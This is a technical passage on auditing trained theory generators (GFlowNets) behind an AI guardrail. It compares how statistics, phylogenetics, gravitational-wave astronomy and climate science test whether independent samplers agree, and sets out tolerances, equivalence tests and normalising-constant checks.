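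With few runs, the estimate of variation is also poor. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one with ten runs, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. Comparing ranks avoids assuming a bell curve. A new run from the same recipe as ten reference runs has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9 percent, of being the most extreme of the eleven. Establishing a difference at the 5 percent level this way therefore takes at least 19 reference runs, which lower the chance to 1 in 20.

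When two teams each have a recipe, both should supply several runs, and a permutation test should shuffle whole runs instead of single theories. Three runs on each side allow only 20 arrangements, so complete separation in either direction would occur by chance 10 percent of the time. With four runs on each side, that falls to 3 percent. If runs of each recipe vary by 0.06 and the recipes' averages differ by 0.09, about eight runs of each give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

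### How much real training runs vary

The best evidence on variation between runs comes from language models, which are easier to compare at scale than theory generators because researchers have released many separately trained copies. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five model sizes. Training followed a highly consistent course in most runs, but a few were outliers. A standard deviation can misrepresent such a pattern. If one run in 20 is an outlier, a set of ten reference runs will include no outliers 60 percent of the time.

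Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each model size by how much their predictions for the next piece of text differed. The runs became more alike early in training, then less alike, then slowly more alike again, even though every model's predictions kept improving on average. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they began, and for rare words the runs ended further apart than they began. This is a reason to measure variation between theory generators separately for improbable theories, and not to treat falling training error as proof that runs are converging.

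Two studies of one training method show that the variation between runs can depend on what is measured. The method trains a language model on an artificial language of nested brackets before training it on ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the method improved the average score on a set of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three runs, but its effect on a test of grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found larger variation across several languages, with some identical set-ups producing a gain in one run and a loss in another. Investigators therefore need to measure the variation between runs separately for each claim they test.

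Repeated training runs also need to vary every source of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five language models and measured the standard deviation of their final error. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five models per group are too few to rank the two sources, but the figures suggest that fixing one leaves most of the variation in place.

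Models that share most of their weights do not count as separate runs. BatchEnsemble, for example, saves memory by having all its members share one large set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with separately trained networks on a set of small photographs. The Jensen-Shannon divergence among members was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the separate networks. The experiments were small, and BatchEnsemble's developers had reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

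If investigators used such members as reference runs, they would underestimate the normal variation and wrongly fault sound generators. Using several saved versions of one run, or generators adapted from one pretrained network, carries the same risk. Comparing every pair of runs doesn't increase the number of independent runs. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained 15 models and averaged over all 105 pairs. That is reasonable for calculating an average, but one unusual model affects 14 of the pairs, so a margin of error that treats the pairs as 105 independent results would be too narrow.

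### Testing against a tolerance

With enough draws, a test will find a difference between almost any two generators. If one gives T4 a probability of 0.100 and another 0.101, a test with about 1.4 million draws from each will detect the gap 80 percent of the time, even though a gap that small may not matter to anyone. With too few draws, a test can miss differences that do matter. For example, 100 draws are usually not enough to distinguish A from D. If an auditor tests for any difference at all, good generators can therefore fail because the auditor took many draws, and bad ones can pass because the auditor took few.

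An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the auditor declares a match only if the data rule this out. The auditor calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the generators match on that statement. A pair whose gap equals the tolerance has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing. If the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, the generators differ by too much. If it crosses the limit, the auditor needs more draws.

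The tolerance here is the 0.05 gap between the correct probability of harm and the guardrail's limit. If both generators give exactly 0.30, about 1,440 draws from each are enough for an 80 percent chance of confirming the match. A tolerance of 0.01 would require 25 times as many draws.

Comparing whole distributions can take more draws when the test allows a tolerance than when it checks for exact equality. Chan and colleagues report that with k theories and a fixed tolerance in total variation, the number of draws grows as k/log k instead of k^(2/3). If the measure is the square root of the sum of squared differences, allowing a tolerance increases the number of draws by at most a constant factor. But that measure can stay small even when many rare theories are lost.

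An equivalence test between two finished generators needs no further training runs, because its result applies only to those two. Developers who want to claim that their recipe produces matching generators have to test several runs. If the probability for T4 varies by 0.06 between runs, the recipe could produce one pair that matches within 0.05 and another that doesn't.

### Sharing random numbers

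Sampling noise arises because each generator draws its own random numbers. An auditor who controls these numbers can give both generators the same ones. Suppose a generator draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns T1 if it is below 0.40, T2 if it is below 0.70, T3 if it is below 0.90, and T4 otherwise. If A and B both work this way and receive the same numbers, they return the same theory every time, compared with 30 percent of the time when their numbers are independent.

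D's thresholds would be 0.36, 0.63 and 0.81. With shared numbers, D returns a different theory from A whenever the number falls between one of D's thresholds and A's corresponding threshold, which happens 20 percent of the time. If the generators use the numbers in the same way, a single mismatch proves that they differ. Fourteen shared draws have a 96 percent chance of containing at least one mismatch, whereas an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with independent draws requires 240 draws per generator.

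Shared numbers can also show that two generators match. If the generators return the same theory on at least 99 percent of shared draws, their marginals differ by at most 0.01 on any statement, because a statement's truth value can change only when the theory changes. The mismatch rate is therefore an upper limit on total variation. If 300 shared draws contain no mismatch, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that total variation is below about 0.01, however many theories exist. A general test would take hundreds of millions of draws.

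The mismatch rate depends on how each generator uses the random numbers to pick a theory. If B listed the four theories in reverse order, it would have the same distribution as A but match it on only 20 percent of shared draws, less often than if the two used independent numbers. A high mismatch rate therefore doesn't prove that the distributions differ, though a low one still proves that they are close.

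GFlowNets that build theories in different orders have this problem. Suppose a theory has two possible links, each present independently with probability one half. One generator uses the first random number to decide link 1 and the second to decide link 2, while another does the reverse. Their distributions are identical, but given the same random numbers they return the same graph only half the time. When the construction order can vary, even generators with the same design may split the flow among paths differently, because many splits give the same final probabilities. Fixing the construction order, or fixing both the backward probabilities and the order in which available steps are listed, removes this freedom once training is exact.

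Work on *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, first showed how closely the outputs of separately trained networks can match when the networks share the same random numbers. In 2023, *The Journey, Not the Destination* reported that separately trained models produced nearly indistinguishable images when given the same random seed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found the same across different network designs when the starting noise was the only source of randomness. Two older kinds of image generator did not show this match. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on separate sets of about 100,000 faces and obtained nearly identical new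 faces from the same noise. Networks trained on 100 or fewer images instead reproduced faces from their own training sets.

Later work limits what can be concluded from such a match. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that a simple formula using only the average image and the correlations between pixels predicts much of the similarity. When they divided the training images so that these statistics differed, the outputs matched much less closely. Two networks could therefore produce similar images while differing on more complex patterns. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that models trained on separate sets of faces diverged in this way in the last stages of noise removal.

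Wang and colleagues also explain why the older generators' outputs don't match across training runs. The generators' random inputs can be rotated without changing the distribution of outputs, so each run may map the same input to a different image. GFlowNets have a similar freedom because they can build the same object in different orders.

Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, used models that add fresh noise at every step. The average similarity between images was 0.91 when the models shared that noise and 0.02 when they didn't, while sharing the starting noise made little difference. An auditor of theory generators that keep making random choices would likewise have to share the random number at every construction step.

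Emmerling and colleagues also obtained very similar images from two models each trained on only 500 butterfly pictures. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right distribution. It also doesn't provide the upper limit on total variation, because that limit requires exact matches. Even an exact match between two generators removes only the sampling noise from their comparison, so the auditor still needs several training runs to find out whether the next run would match too.

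## How other sciences compare independent samplers

Researchers in four older fields run their samplers or models several times and have conventions for deciding when the runs differ too much. Users of Markov chains, evolutionary biologists and gravitational-wave astronomers compare runs that target the same exact posterior, as theory generators with matched inputs do. Climate scientists compare models that have no such common target.

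### Markov chains and the R-hat ratio

A Markov chain sampler run for unlimited time would visit each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. Real runs are finite, so users start several chains at scattered points and check whether they settle on the same distribution. The most common check is a ratio called R-hat (R̂), which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed in 1992.

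Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, set out the current version. Take several chains of N draws each. Let W be the average variance within the chains, and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N × W + V ] / W )

If the chains share a distribution, V is about W/N and the ratio is close to 1. If they cover different regions, V is larger and the ratio rises. Users first cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so the ratio also rises when a single chain is still drifting.

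Suppose four chains each take 1,000 draws from the illustrative posterior. Three sample it correctly, but the fourth never reaches T3, like generator C. The mean estimates of the probability of harm are 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.125. The variance of these four means is 0.0077 and the average variance within the chains is 0.185, so R-hat is 1.02 whether or not the chains are halved.

These four chains would have passed under the 1992 R-hat cut-off of 1.1, but they fail under the new one of 1.01. Vehtari and colleagues lowered the cut-off after more than 25 years of experience, partly because R-hat can dip below 1.1 long before the chains have converged.

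Chains can differ considerably and still pass even the new cut-off. In long chains, an R-hat of 1.01 corresponds to a V of about 2 percent of W. For a statement with probability 0.30, W is 0.21, so the chains' answers can pass with a standard deviation of 0.065, which is more than the guardrail's tolerance of 0.05. Rare theories affect the ratio even less. If two of four chains never return a theory whose probability is 0.01, R-hat for that theory is 1.003.

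Vehtari and colleagues also changed what the ratio compares. They simulated sets of four chains in which one chain had a third of the variance of the others. The old ratio stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions because the chains had the same mean. The revised version replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws. It then repeats the calculation on the draws' distances from the median, which detects a chain whose draws vary too little. The revision makes no difference for a yes-or-no statement, since the ranks take only two values. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and enough draws to provide as much information as 400 independent ones.

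None of this helps when every chain misses the same theory. If all four chains lacked T3, they would all give 0.125 for the probability of harm, and R-hat would be 1.00. *Bilby-MCMC* (2021), which introduces a sampler for gravitational-wave astronomy, includes a test on a 15-dimensional distribution with two equal peaks, eight standard deviations apart in each dimension. A single ordinary chain found only one peak, but the sampler found both when it ran chains at 16 "temperatures". The hotter chains explore a flattened version of the distribution, where crossing between peaks is easier, and sometimes swap positions with the ordinary chain.

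*On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) computes the R̂ ratio separately at each quantile of the distribution and catches some failures that other versions miss. The paper still calls diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

### Evolutionary trees

Biologists who work out how species descended from common ancestors sample family trees from a posterior, and these trees play the same role as theories. Kelly, Ryder and Clarté (2021) note in *Lagged couplings diagnose Markov chain Monte Carlo phylogenetic inference* that the number of possible trees grows faster than exponentially with the number of species, and that the posterior often has several peaks.

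Comparing whole trees can be uninformative. In *Quantifying MCMC exploration of phylogenetic tree space*, Whidden and Matsen (2014) ran ten very long chains on each of 17 sets of genetic sequences and kept 7.5 million trees per set. In two of the sets, no tree appeared twice. Much of that variety was meaningless. For example, one set contained nine identical sequences, which can be arranged in 2,027,025 ways that cannot be distinguished using the data. Whidden and Matsen advise keeping one copy of each sequence, which corresponds to merging duplicate theories.

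Biologists therefore compare groupings of species. Cutting any branch of a tree divides the species into two groups, a division called a *split*. A split's frequency, or marginal, is the share of sampled trees that contain it. To compare runs, biologists take every split that appears in more than 10 percent of the trees in at least one run, calculate the standard deviation of its frequency across the runs, and average the results to get the *average standard deviation of split frequencies*, or ASDSF. The manual of MrBayes, a widely used program, describes a value below 0.01 as a very good sign of convergence and says that 0.01 to 0.05 may be adequate for some purposes.

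The average can hide a serious error. Suppose a split has a frequency of 0.30 in one run and 0.125 in another, and the two runs match exactly on 19 other splits. The standard deviation for the first split is 0.124, but the average over all 20 is 0.006, which passes. The average also excludes any split that appears in 9 percent of one run's trees and in none of the other's.

Runs that all miss the same peak are a bigger problem. In one data set, with 27 species, Whidden and Matsen found a second peak that holds about 20 percent of the posterior, the same share as T3 in the illustrative example. The central trees of the two peaks are only two rearrangements apart, but the tree in between is so improbable that no run visited it. In one test, eight separate runs reached an ASDSF below 0.01 although none had visited the second peak. R-hat was at most 1.001, and the effective number of draws for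 the length of the tree was 3,054. Because the runs missed the second peak, four splits received 95 to 99 percent support when they should have received 75 to 80.

Whidden and Matsen ran each set-up ten times on this data set, stopping the runs when they passed the 0.01 cut-off or reached 100 million steps. Some runs used a single ordinary chain, and others linked an ordinary chain to three hotter ones.

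| Separate runs compared | Repeats that found both peaks, ordinary chains | Repeats that found both peaks, linked chains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 8 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Whidden and Matsen recommend at least three runs, rather than the two that MrBayes used by default, because a single run that reaches the second peak raises the ASDSF and keeps the others going. They also suggest watching how long the runs take to pass the convergence check. The eight runs that missed the peak stopped after 740,000 steps, whereas the average for that set-up was 82 million. A sampler biased against smaller peaks would finish sooner, and the usual checks could not detect the bias.

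Measuring distances between whole trees does not solve this. Whidden and Matsen built a version of R-hat based on the number of rearrangements that separate two trees. On the 27-species data, it came to 1.001 for two ordinary runs, even though that set-up never found both peaks.

Kelly and colleagues go further by linking the random choices of two chains. Each chain on its own still behaves like a normal sampler, but the two tend to become more alike until they reach the same tree, and from then on they stay together. One chain gets a head start of L steps. If M is the step at which the leading chain reaches the position where the two meet, then after s steps

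total variation from the posterior ≤ average of max(0, (M − L − s)/L, rounded up)

With a head start of 1,000 steps and s = 10,000, a pair that meets by step 11,000 contributes 0, and a pair that meets in the next 1,000 steps contributes 1. If 5 percent of pairs fall into the second group and none take longer, the bound is 0.05.

This bound is on the distance from the posterior, because the rule for accepting moves guarantees that each chain would eventually reach it. A trained generator has no such guarantee, so sharing random numbers between two generators only bounds their distance from each other. The estimated bound can be too low if most pairs of chains start in the same peak and meet early, so Kelly and colleagues start the chains far apart and lengthen the head start until the result stops changing.

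### Gravitational waves

When two black holes merge, detectors record a gravitational wave, and astronomers infer about 15 quantities from it, including the masses, the distance and the position in the sky. Once they have chosen a prior and models of the signal and detector noise, the posterior is fixed. Astronomers compare samplers by computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their posterior samples for each quantity separately.

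Other sciences usually base their threshold for agreement on repeated runs. In *Bayesian inference for compact binary coalescences with BILBY*, Romero-Shaw and colleagues (2020) checked the sampling program Bilby against an older one, LALInference. They first took two LALInference runs with identical settings on GW150914, the first merger detected, and resampled each run 100 times. The average divergence between the two runs was typically 0.0007 nats, and the maximum was 0.0015. When comparing the two programs, they accepted anything below 0.0015 as a match and inspected larger values by eye, then judged that values up to about 0.002 were also consistent.

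Romero-Shaw and colleagues analysed 11 events with both programs. The divergence between the two sets of results was below 0.0015 for every quantity in six events and below 0.002 in three more. The largest divergence, 0.0064, was mostly an artefact of the calculation, which smoothed the samples into a curve and handled a sharp edge in the posterior badly. They had not yet explained the other large value.

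How strict a fixed threshold is also depends on the number of samples. Romero-Shaw and colleagues found that two sets of samples from the same bell curve diverged by up to about 0.0010 nats with 2,000 samples and 0.0004 with 5,000. A threshold of 0.0015 nats is therefore close to the noise when there are few samples, but allows a small real difference when there are many.

Units can also cause confusion. *The Sequential Monte Carlo goes NUTS* (2026) tests a new sampler with 100 independent runs on GW150914 and reports divergences generally below or very close to a threshold of 1.5 millibits. This threshold equals 0.0010 nats, which is about 30 percent stricter than 0.0015 nats. Romero-Shaw and colleagues labelled their values as bits in the first version of their paper and later corrected the label to nats.

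The threshold is meant for comparing samplers with the same target. Changing the signal model typically moves the posterior by up to about 0.02 nats, ten times the looser threshold. An astronomer who didn't know that two teams had used different signal models could easily blame their samplers for the difference.

#### Trained networks against older samplers

Astronomers now use the same comparison for neural networks. DINGO, a network trained on simulated signals, produces posterior samples for a new event in about 20 seconds, while older programs take hours to months. In *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2021) compared DINGO with LALInference on eight events. The average divergence was 0.0009 nats, close to the 0.0007 between repeated LALInference runs. But only two events stayed below 0.002 nats on every quantity, and the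 other six each exceeded it on one to three.

A year later, the team used a more complex signal model and a wider prior without enlarging the network. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports larger errors and a way to correct them.

| Divergence from LALInference, in nats | GW150914, average | GW150914, largest | GW151012, average | GW151012, largest |
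|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINGO | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 0.0090 | 0.0534 |
| DINGO, corrected | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0022 |
| Bilby | 0.0018 | 0.0040 | 0.0011 | 0.0041 |

Bilby, an established sampler, exceeds the 0.002 threshold on both events. Repeated runs of one program share its quirks, so a threshold based on them can be too strict for comparing two different programs. The result doesn't show which program is inaccurate, and Dax and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining differences may come from LALInference.

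The correction gives each sample a weight, its target score divided by the probability with which the network produces it. Samples that the network returns too often then count for less. If the network matches the posterior, all the weights are equal. The *sample efficiency* measures how close they are to that:

efficiency = (sum of weights)² / (number of samples × sum of squared weights)

Across 42 events, the median efficiency was 10.9 percent with one signal model and 4.4 percent with another. Low values often indicated a problem with the data. The efficiency was about 0.001 percent on a stretch of recording with a detector glitch and no signal.

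In the illustrative example, generator D, which returns T4 too often, has an efficiency of 95 percent. Generator C scores 100 percent even though it never returns T3, because the theories it does return are in the right proportions to each other. C's omission shows up in the average weight, which estimates the normalising constant Z and is 20 for D but only 16 for C.

Dax and colleagues expect DINGO to avoid C's fault because its training error becomes infinite if it gives zero probability to anything possible under the posterior. A GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples lacks this protection, so the weights are less reassuring for theory generators than for DINGO.

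*Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025) again uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare corrected DINGO samples with Bilby's. But when astronomers apply the divergence to one quantity at a time, they can miss differences in how the quantities vary together, as with generators E and F earlier.

### Climate models

Climate scientists want to know how much of the disagreement between projections comes from the models. The weather is chaotic, so even one model gives different results if it starts from slightly different conditions. In 2009, Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton split the variance of climate projections into three parts:

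total = model differences + natural variability + emissions scenarios

The last part reflects how much greenhouse gas people might emit, and nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) explains how Hawkins and Sutton estimated the other two. They had 15 models, generally with one run each. They drew a smooth curve through each run and treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the wiggles around it as natural variability. They used the variance between the curves as the model part.

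Natural variability can also include fluctuations that last for decades. These bend the smooth curve, and the method then counts them as differences between models. To avoid this, Lehner and colleagues used seven models that research centres had already run 16 to 100 times each, from different starting conditions. The average over a model's runs gives its response, and the scatter among them gives its natural variability.

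They also measured the error of the old method by treating runs of a single model as if they came from different models. The model part should then have been zero, but for global temperature it reached about 10 percent of the total around 2020, and for global precipitation about 25 percent. For temperature over the British Isles it peaked at 10 to 50 percent, depending on which model supplied the runs.

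This error can change the conclusion. For local precipitation four decades ahead, the old method attributed a global average of 59 percent of the uncertainty to model differences in each of two large collections of models. The figure was 34 percent for the seven models with repeated runs. The sets of models differ, but Lehner and colleagues consider the gap consistent with the old method counting natural variability as model differences.

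Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove all the noise, since an average over 16 runs still has a sixteenth of the natural variance. The models also differ in how variable they are, so the scatter among one model's runs is a poor estimate of the noise in another's. At the start of the projections, the estimated share of uncertainty in global temperature that comes from natural variability differs by almost 50 percentage points depending on which model is used.

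The models are also not fully independent. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement* points out that they share components and code, which can make projections look more certain than they are.

### What carries over to theory generators

| Field | Quantity compared | Noise floor | Usual cut-off | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains | Average of one quantity | Variance within chains | R-hat below 1.01 | All chains miss the same peak |
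| Evolutionary trees | Frequency of each split | Small differences between runs, set by custom | ASDSF below 0.01 | Eight runs pass without a peak that holds 20 percent |
| Gravitational waves | Distribution of one quantity | Divergence between two identical runs | 0.0015 or 0.002 nats | Smoothing causes a false alarm |
| Climate | Average response of each model | Scatter among runs of one model | None | Natural variability passes for model differences |

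The thresholds don't transfer well. R-hat measures the difference between chains relative to the spread within them, so the same R-hat allows larger differences when the posterior is wide. But a guardrail needs a limit on the probability of harm that doesn't depend on the spread. The divergence threshold of 0.002 nats reflects one program, one event and a particular number of samples.

The method astronomers used to set that threshold is more useful. The earlier test of generator D against ten reference runs uses the same method, with more runs to measure the variation. Investigators still need to set a tolerance in advance, because a poor recipe with widely varying runs would make almost any generator look like a match.

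Drawing more samples from a trained generator does not correct its errors the way running a Markov chain longer does. For generators, the advice to use four chains therefore means using four training runs, and the advice to scatter the chains' starting points means varying both the starting weights and how each run explores during training. In the 27-species data, three runs with linked chains found both peaks more reliably than eight runs without them, which suggests that better exploration can matter more than extra runs.

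The climate test also applies directly to AI theory generators. Before comparing two recipes, investigators can split one recipe's training runs into two groups and carry out the whole analysis as if the groups came from different recipes. Any difference beyond ordinary sampling error comes from a fault in the method.

Climate science is also the closest precedent when teams have chosen different priors. Climate models rest on different equations and approximations, so running them for longer would not make them agree, and no sampler can supply the correct answer. Lehner and colleagues gave more weight to models that reproduce the warming observed since 1981, which brought the projections of two generations of models closer together. Teams with different priors can likewise compare their generators' predictions with new observations.

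## Finding the cause of a difference

When two generators differ by more than the tolerance, investigators should first rule out sampling noise and ordinary variation between training runs, using the tests described earlier. They should then check that the targets match before looking for a fault in either generator.

Having both teams' scoring functions rate the same list of theories is a more direct check that they share a target than comparing their documentation. If the targets match, the ratio of the two teams' scores is the same for every theory. The ratio need not be 1, because dividing by Z cancels any common factor. In the illustrative example, the language that makes T3 and T4 one bit longer halves their scores and leaves the other two unchanged, so sound generators trained on the two sets of scores should differ. If the ratio is constant but the generators still differ, at least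 one of them has missed the posterior they share.

### Dividing probability by target score

A sound generator returns each theory with probability equal to its target score divided by Z, so the ratio of probability to target score is 1/Z for every theory. An auditor can check whether this ratio is constant without knowing Z.

| Illustrative theory | Target score | Ratio for A | Ratio for C | Ratio for D |
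|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.045 |
| T2 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.045 |
| T3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |
| T4 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.095 |

D fails as soon as the test includes T4, whose ratio is about twice that of the other theories. C is harder to catch because its ratio is 0.0625 for every theory it returns. It passes a test on its own draws, however many the auditor collects, and fails only when someone supplies T3, for example from A's output. So each generator should score the theories the other returned as well as its own.

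The check requires the generator's probability for a given theory, which can be hard to compute for a GFlowNet because many paths may lead to the same theory. Deleu and colleagues note that a graph with k links has k! paths, one for each order of adding the links, so ten links give 3.6 million. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) avoids listing the paths by working up from smaller graphs, using the probabilities of reaching the graphs one link smaller to calculate the probability of reaching each partial graph. This is quick for ten links, which have only 1,024 subsets, but 30 links have about a billion.

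For larger theories, an auditor can test single paths, since the balance condition from the first section must hold on each of them. The auditor takes the supplied theory apart in a random order and compares the two sides of the condition along that path. Suppose C returns T3 with probability 0.0001 instead of zero. The left side is 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016 and the right side is 4, which gives a squared logarithmic error of 61. The error on the other three theories is almost zero.

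Researchers often reduce this check to a correlation. In an experiment on molecules, Whitammer and colleagues correlated the logarithms of each molecule's probability and score. For a perfect sampler, the two logarithms differ by a constant, log Z, so the correlation is 1. But an imperfect sampler can also have a correlation of 1. For example, if a generator samples in proportion to the square of the target score, the logarithms are perfectly correlated, but the slope is 2 instead of 1 and the ratios fall from 0.067 for T1 to 0.017 for T4. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem about a similar measure based on ranks in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*.

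The slope is therefore worth reporting along with the correlation. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on small molecules in which the slope was 0.58 after training. At that slope, a molecule with ten times the score of another is only 3.8 times as likely to appear.

### Comparing normalising constants

A GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance learns its own estimate of Z, so comparing two estimates takes almost no extra work. C learns 16, while a sound generator learns 20, and the difference of 4 is T3's target score. The comparison works only if both teams use the same units for the score, because multiplying every score by the same factor changes Z but not the posterior.

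If the two estimates differ, the larger one is usually closer to the truth. This follows from an analysis by Whitammer and colleagues of GFlowNets that train on their own samples. Once the learned constant has settled,

log(learned constant) = log Z − (Kullback-Leibler divergence of the generator from the target)

The divergence, which here compares probabilities of paths, is never negative, so the learned constant cannot settle above Z. For C the divergence is 0.22 nats, which lowers the constant from 20 to 16. For D it is 0.037 nats, which lowers the constant to 19.3. C's missing theory is therefore much easier to detect from the learned constant than D's misplaced weight.

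The formula may not hold for a generator that trains on other samples or whose constant is still changing. The auditor can instead estimate Z by averaging the weights of the finished generator's samples, as in the DINGO correction.

Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks*, used such a weighted estimate on two artificial landscapes with known totals. One landscape had nine bell-shaped peaks. GFlowNets that trained only on their own samples underestimated the logarithm of the total by 1.30 on average, which corresponds to an estimate of 27 percent of the correct total. A sampler that had found two or three of nine equal peaks would give about the same figure. Adding random noise to the training paths to encourage exploration reduced the error to 0.003. On the other landscape, a ten-dimensional funnel with no separate peaks, both kinds of training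 came within 0.03 of the correct logarithm.

### When each generator finds a different peak

Suppose the posterior has two peaks, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The target scores of the theories in the first peak add up to 12, and those in the second add up to 8. Generator G finds only the first peak and generator H only the second, and each samples its own peak perfectly. Each passes the ratio check on its own draws, but G and H never produce the same theory. The total variation distance between G and H is 1, the largest possible value.

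The variety across the two generators is warranted because both peaks belong in the posterior, but neither generator is sound. An auditor who assumed that one of them must be right would discard a real peak. If an action does harm only under the theories in the second peak, the correct probability of harm is 0.4, but G gives 0 and H gives 1.

Averaging the generators equally gives each peak 0.5, because the average reflects the number of generators rather than the evidence. Weighting them by their normalising constants gives 12/20 and 8/20, which restores 0.6 and 0.4. Small errors in the constants have a limited effect; if G's constant were 10 percent too high, the first peak would get 0.62.

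With more than two generators, the auditor has to count each peak once. If nine training runs find the first peak and one finds the second, averaging the runs equally gives the first peak a probability of 0.90. Weighting all ten runs by their constants gives a worse estimate, 0.93, because it counts the first peak's 12 units nine times. Many runs may find a peak because it is easy to find, so the share of runs that find it is a poor guide to its probability.

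Weighting by constants also fails when generators partly overlap, as A and C do. A more general method pools the theories and weights each by its target score divided by its probability in the pool. In an equal pool of A and C, T3 has probability 0.10 and a weight of 40, while the other theories each have a weight of 17.8. Multiplying each theory's probability by its weight and dividing by the total again gives the exact posterior. The same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.4 for G and H without identifying peaks. However, it requires both generators' probabilities for every theory in the pool.

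Statisticians face the same problem with Markov chains stuck in separate peaks. One remedy is *stacking*, which weights the chains so that their combination best predicts observations held back from the analysis. Stacking needs no normalising constants, so it can combine samplers that don't output probabilities.

Stacking weights don't estimate the posterior, though. Suppose one sampler is stuck on the theory that a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, another is stuck on 10 percent, and the coin lands heads in 51 of 100 tosses. With equal priors, the posterior odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first theory, because each extra head multiplies the odds by nine and there are two more heads than tails. Stacking gives the first theory a weight of only 0.51, since that mixture predicts 51 percent heads. The stacked answer is much better for forecasting because neither theory describes this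 coin, but an auditor who wants to know what the declared prior and likelihood imply needs the posterior. Stacking also can't choose between theories that predict the same observations, such as the two explanations of the liver damage in the drug example.

### How accurate trained GFlowNets are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from problems small enough to compute the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues repeated one such experiment with 20 different true graphs. Each time, they generated 100 observations of five variables, scored all 29,281 possible graphs, and compared the exact marginals with those of a trained GFlowNet. The two correlated strongly for edges, paths and Markov features.

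Whitammer and colleagues used the same kind of problem to compare training methods. Two objectives enforce the balance condition, trajectory balance along a complete path and detailed balance between neighbouring graphs. A third minimises the *reverse KL*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the generator from the target. Some generators trained on their own latest samples and others on a store of earlier ones, which gives broader coverage. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the exact posterior, averaged over 20 repetitions.

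| Objective | Training samples | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance (modified) | Stored | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | Stored | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | Latest | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL | Latest | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL | Stored | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

With five variables, the choice of training samples changes the error of trajectory balance by a factor of about 500, although the objective has the same minimum either way. The error of 0.277 is more than three times the divergence between A and C. Edge marginals gave the same ranking of methods. The stored samples didn't help the reverse KL, because that objective has to reweight them. Whitammer and colleagues attribute the reverse KL's poor results on molecules to the noise that reweighting adds.

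The objective also affects which faults are likely. In another experiment by Whitammer and colleagues, on a 128 × 128 grid with four separate peaks, methods that minimised the divergence of the target from the generator found all four peaks quickly but gave them uneven weights where the weights should have been flat. Trajectory balance also found all four and reproduced them more precisely. Minimising that divergence pushes the generator to cover everything, because the divergence is infinite if the generator misses anything. The reverse KL can stay small when a peak is missing, so a generator can reach a low training error without finding every peak.

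In their own five-variable test, Lahlou and colleagues found a root-mean-square error in edge marginals of 0.018 for a GFlowNet and 0.261 and 0.315 for two rival methods. Even with the GFlowNet's error, the marginal for one of the 20 possible links could be wrong by 0.08, more than the guardrail's tolerance of 0.05, if the other 19 were exact.

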